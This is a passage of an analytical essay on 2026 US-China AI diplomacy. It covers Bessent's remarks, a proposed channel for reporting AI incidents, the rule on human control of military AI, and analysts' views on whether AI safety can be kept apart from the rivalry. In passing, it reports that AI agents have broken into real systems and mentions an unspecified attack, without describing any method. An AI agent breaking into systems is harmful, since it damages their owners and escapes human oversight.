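The attack may have changed what the two governments talked about. In May Bessent described the problem as powerful models in the hands of non-state actors. By September his priority was a channel for AI incidents, and an incident of that sort had been in the news all summer. This is only a correlation, and experts had been suggesting such channels for years. But a common danger seems to explain the choice of this measure better than a thaw in relations, since a thaw would not by itself determine what they agreed on.

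The easing of 2026 is not yet rapprochement by the definition used here, because there is no sign that it will last. The two governments extended their truce for only two months. China has not changed its demands over Taiwan and chips, and in November it dismissed as a smear the allegation that a Chinese agent had become close to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The talks therefore show agreement without rapprochement. The only possible example of agreement in the depths of a crisis is the Bletchley declaration, which China signed with many other countries without conceding anything to the United States in particular.

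A sceptic could fairly say that most of these agreements have been unimportant so far, as Gray would have predicted. The incident channel could become an exception if the governments fill in its missing parts, because a timely warning might prevent a war even without limiting anyone's weapons.

### Whether safety can be kept apart from rivalry

When asked how Washington could cooperate with China on military AI and still try to win the race, Bessent replied that the rule on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The record partly supports him. American chip controls or tariffs came within about two weeks of the meetings at Bletchley, Geneva, Lima and Shenzhen, and China attended all four anyway. Neither side seems to treat a dispute over chips as a reason to stop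 talking about safety.

However, in the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead because Chinese models are dangerous and a strong lead is the best defence against them. If the lead is itself a safety measure, any agreement that slowed American development would make the United States less safe. By that reasoning, safety can be separated from competition only in agreements that do not affect who is ahead. A limit on training could not meet that condition, but an agreement on human control of military decisions may, at least in the vague form that Bessent described.

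Remler, in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026, takes the opposite view, that safety talks cannot be separated from rivalry. That view fits the upper steps of the scale, where each side would have to reveal or give up something that matters in the contest. It fits the lower steps less well, because American and Chinese officials have discussed AI while their governments were sanctioning each other's trade, and the incident channel would have little purpose if the two countries were not rivals.

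Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He also favours keeping up the pressure on China while talking to it. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a bigger lead makes the leader readier to pause, but the laggard needs to fear disaster more before it will join. This suggests that the pressure McGuire favours could work against an agreement. Pressure would help only if China came to expect to lose the race whatever it did, or if Washington offered to relax the pressure in return for restraint.

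Other analysts favor limited talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, with no negotiation. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. The paper also recommends delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts, based on the experience in Geneva. This approach protects the talks from the disputes most likely to derail them, but it also excludes what China most wants, so Beijing would have little reason to accept burdensome commitments.

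This caution reflects a more general view among Brookings authors that the two countries need a minimum of trust before they can agree on limits. That requires less than a rapprochement, and some years of dialogue might be enough to build it. Verification could partly substitute for trust, but American and Chinese engineers would have to develop the methods together or at least accept each other's, which is difficult if they never meet. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing likewise want AI safety channels to stay open during strategic competition.

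Singer, who studied Chinese views of AI risk with Sheehan, thinks 2026 offers a better opening than 2024 did. Biden made his agreement at Lima with two months left in office, while Trump has more than two years to carry out his. AI agents have now broken into real systems, an example nobody at the Geneva talks could cite. Chinese regulators also write about loss of control more than they did in 2024. But Trump often speaks as if he does not believe in the danger, whereas Biden's officials did believe in it. Such an opening also depends heavily on the two countries' leaders, and the last one closed when Biden left office.

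Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce, which expires in January. A successful meeting would reveal little about whether fear of AI leads the two countries to cooperate, because better relations would again encourage cooperation too. If the trade talks broke down and officials kept building the incident channel, that would be much better evidence that a shared danger can keep two rivals in an agreement.
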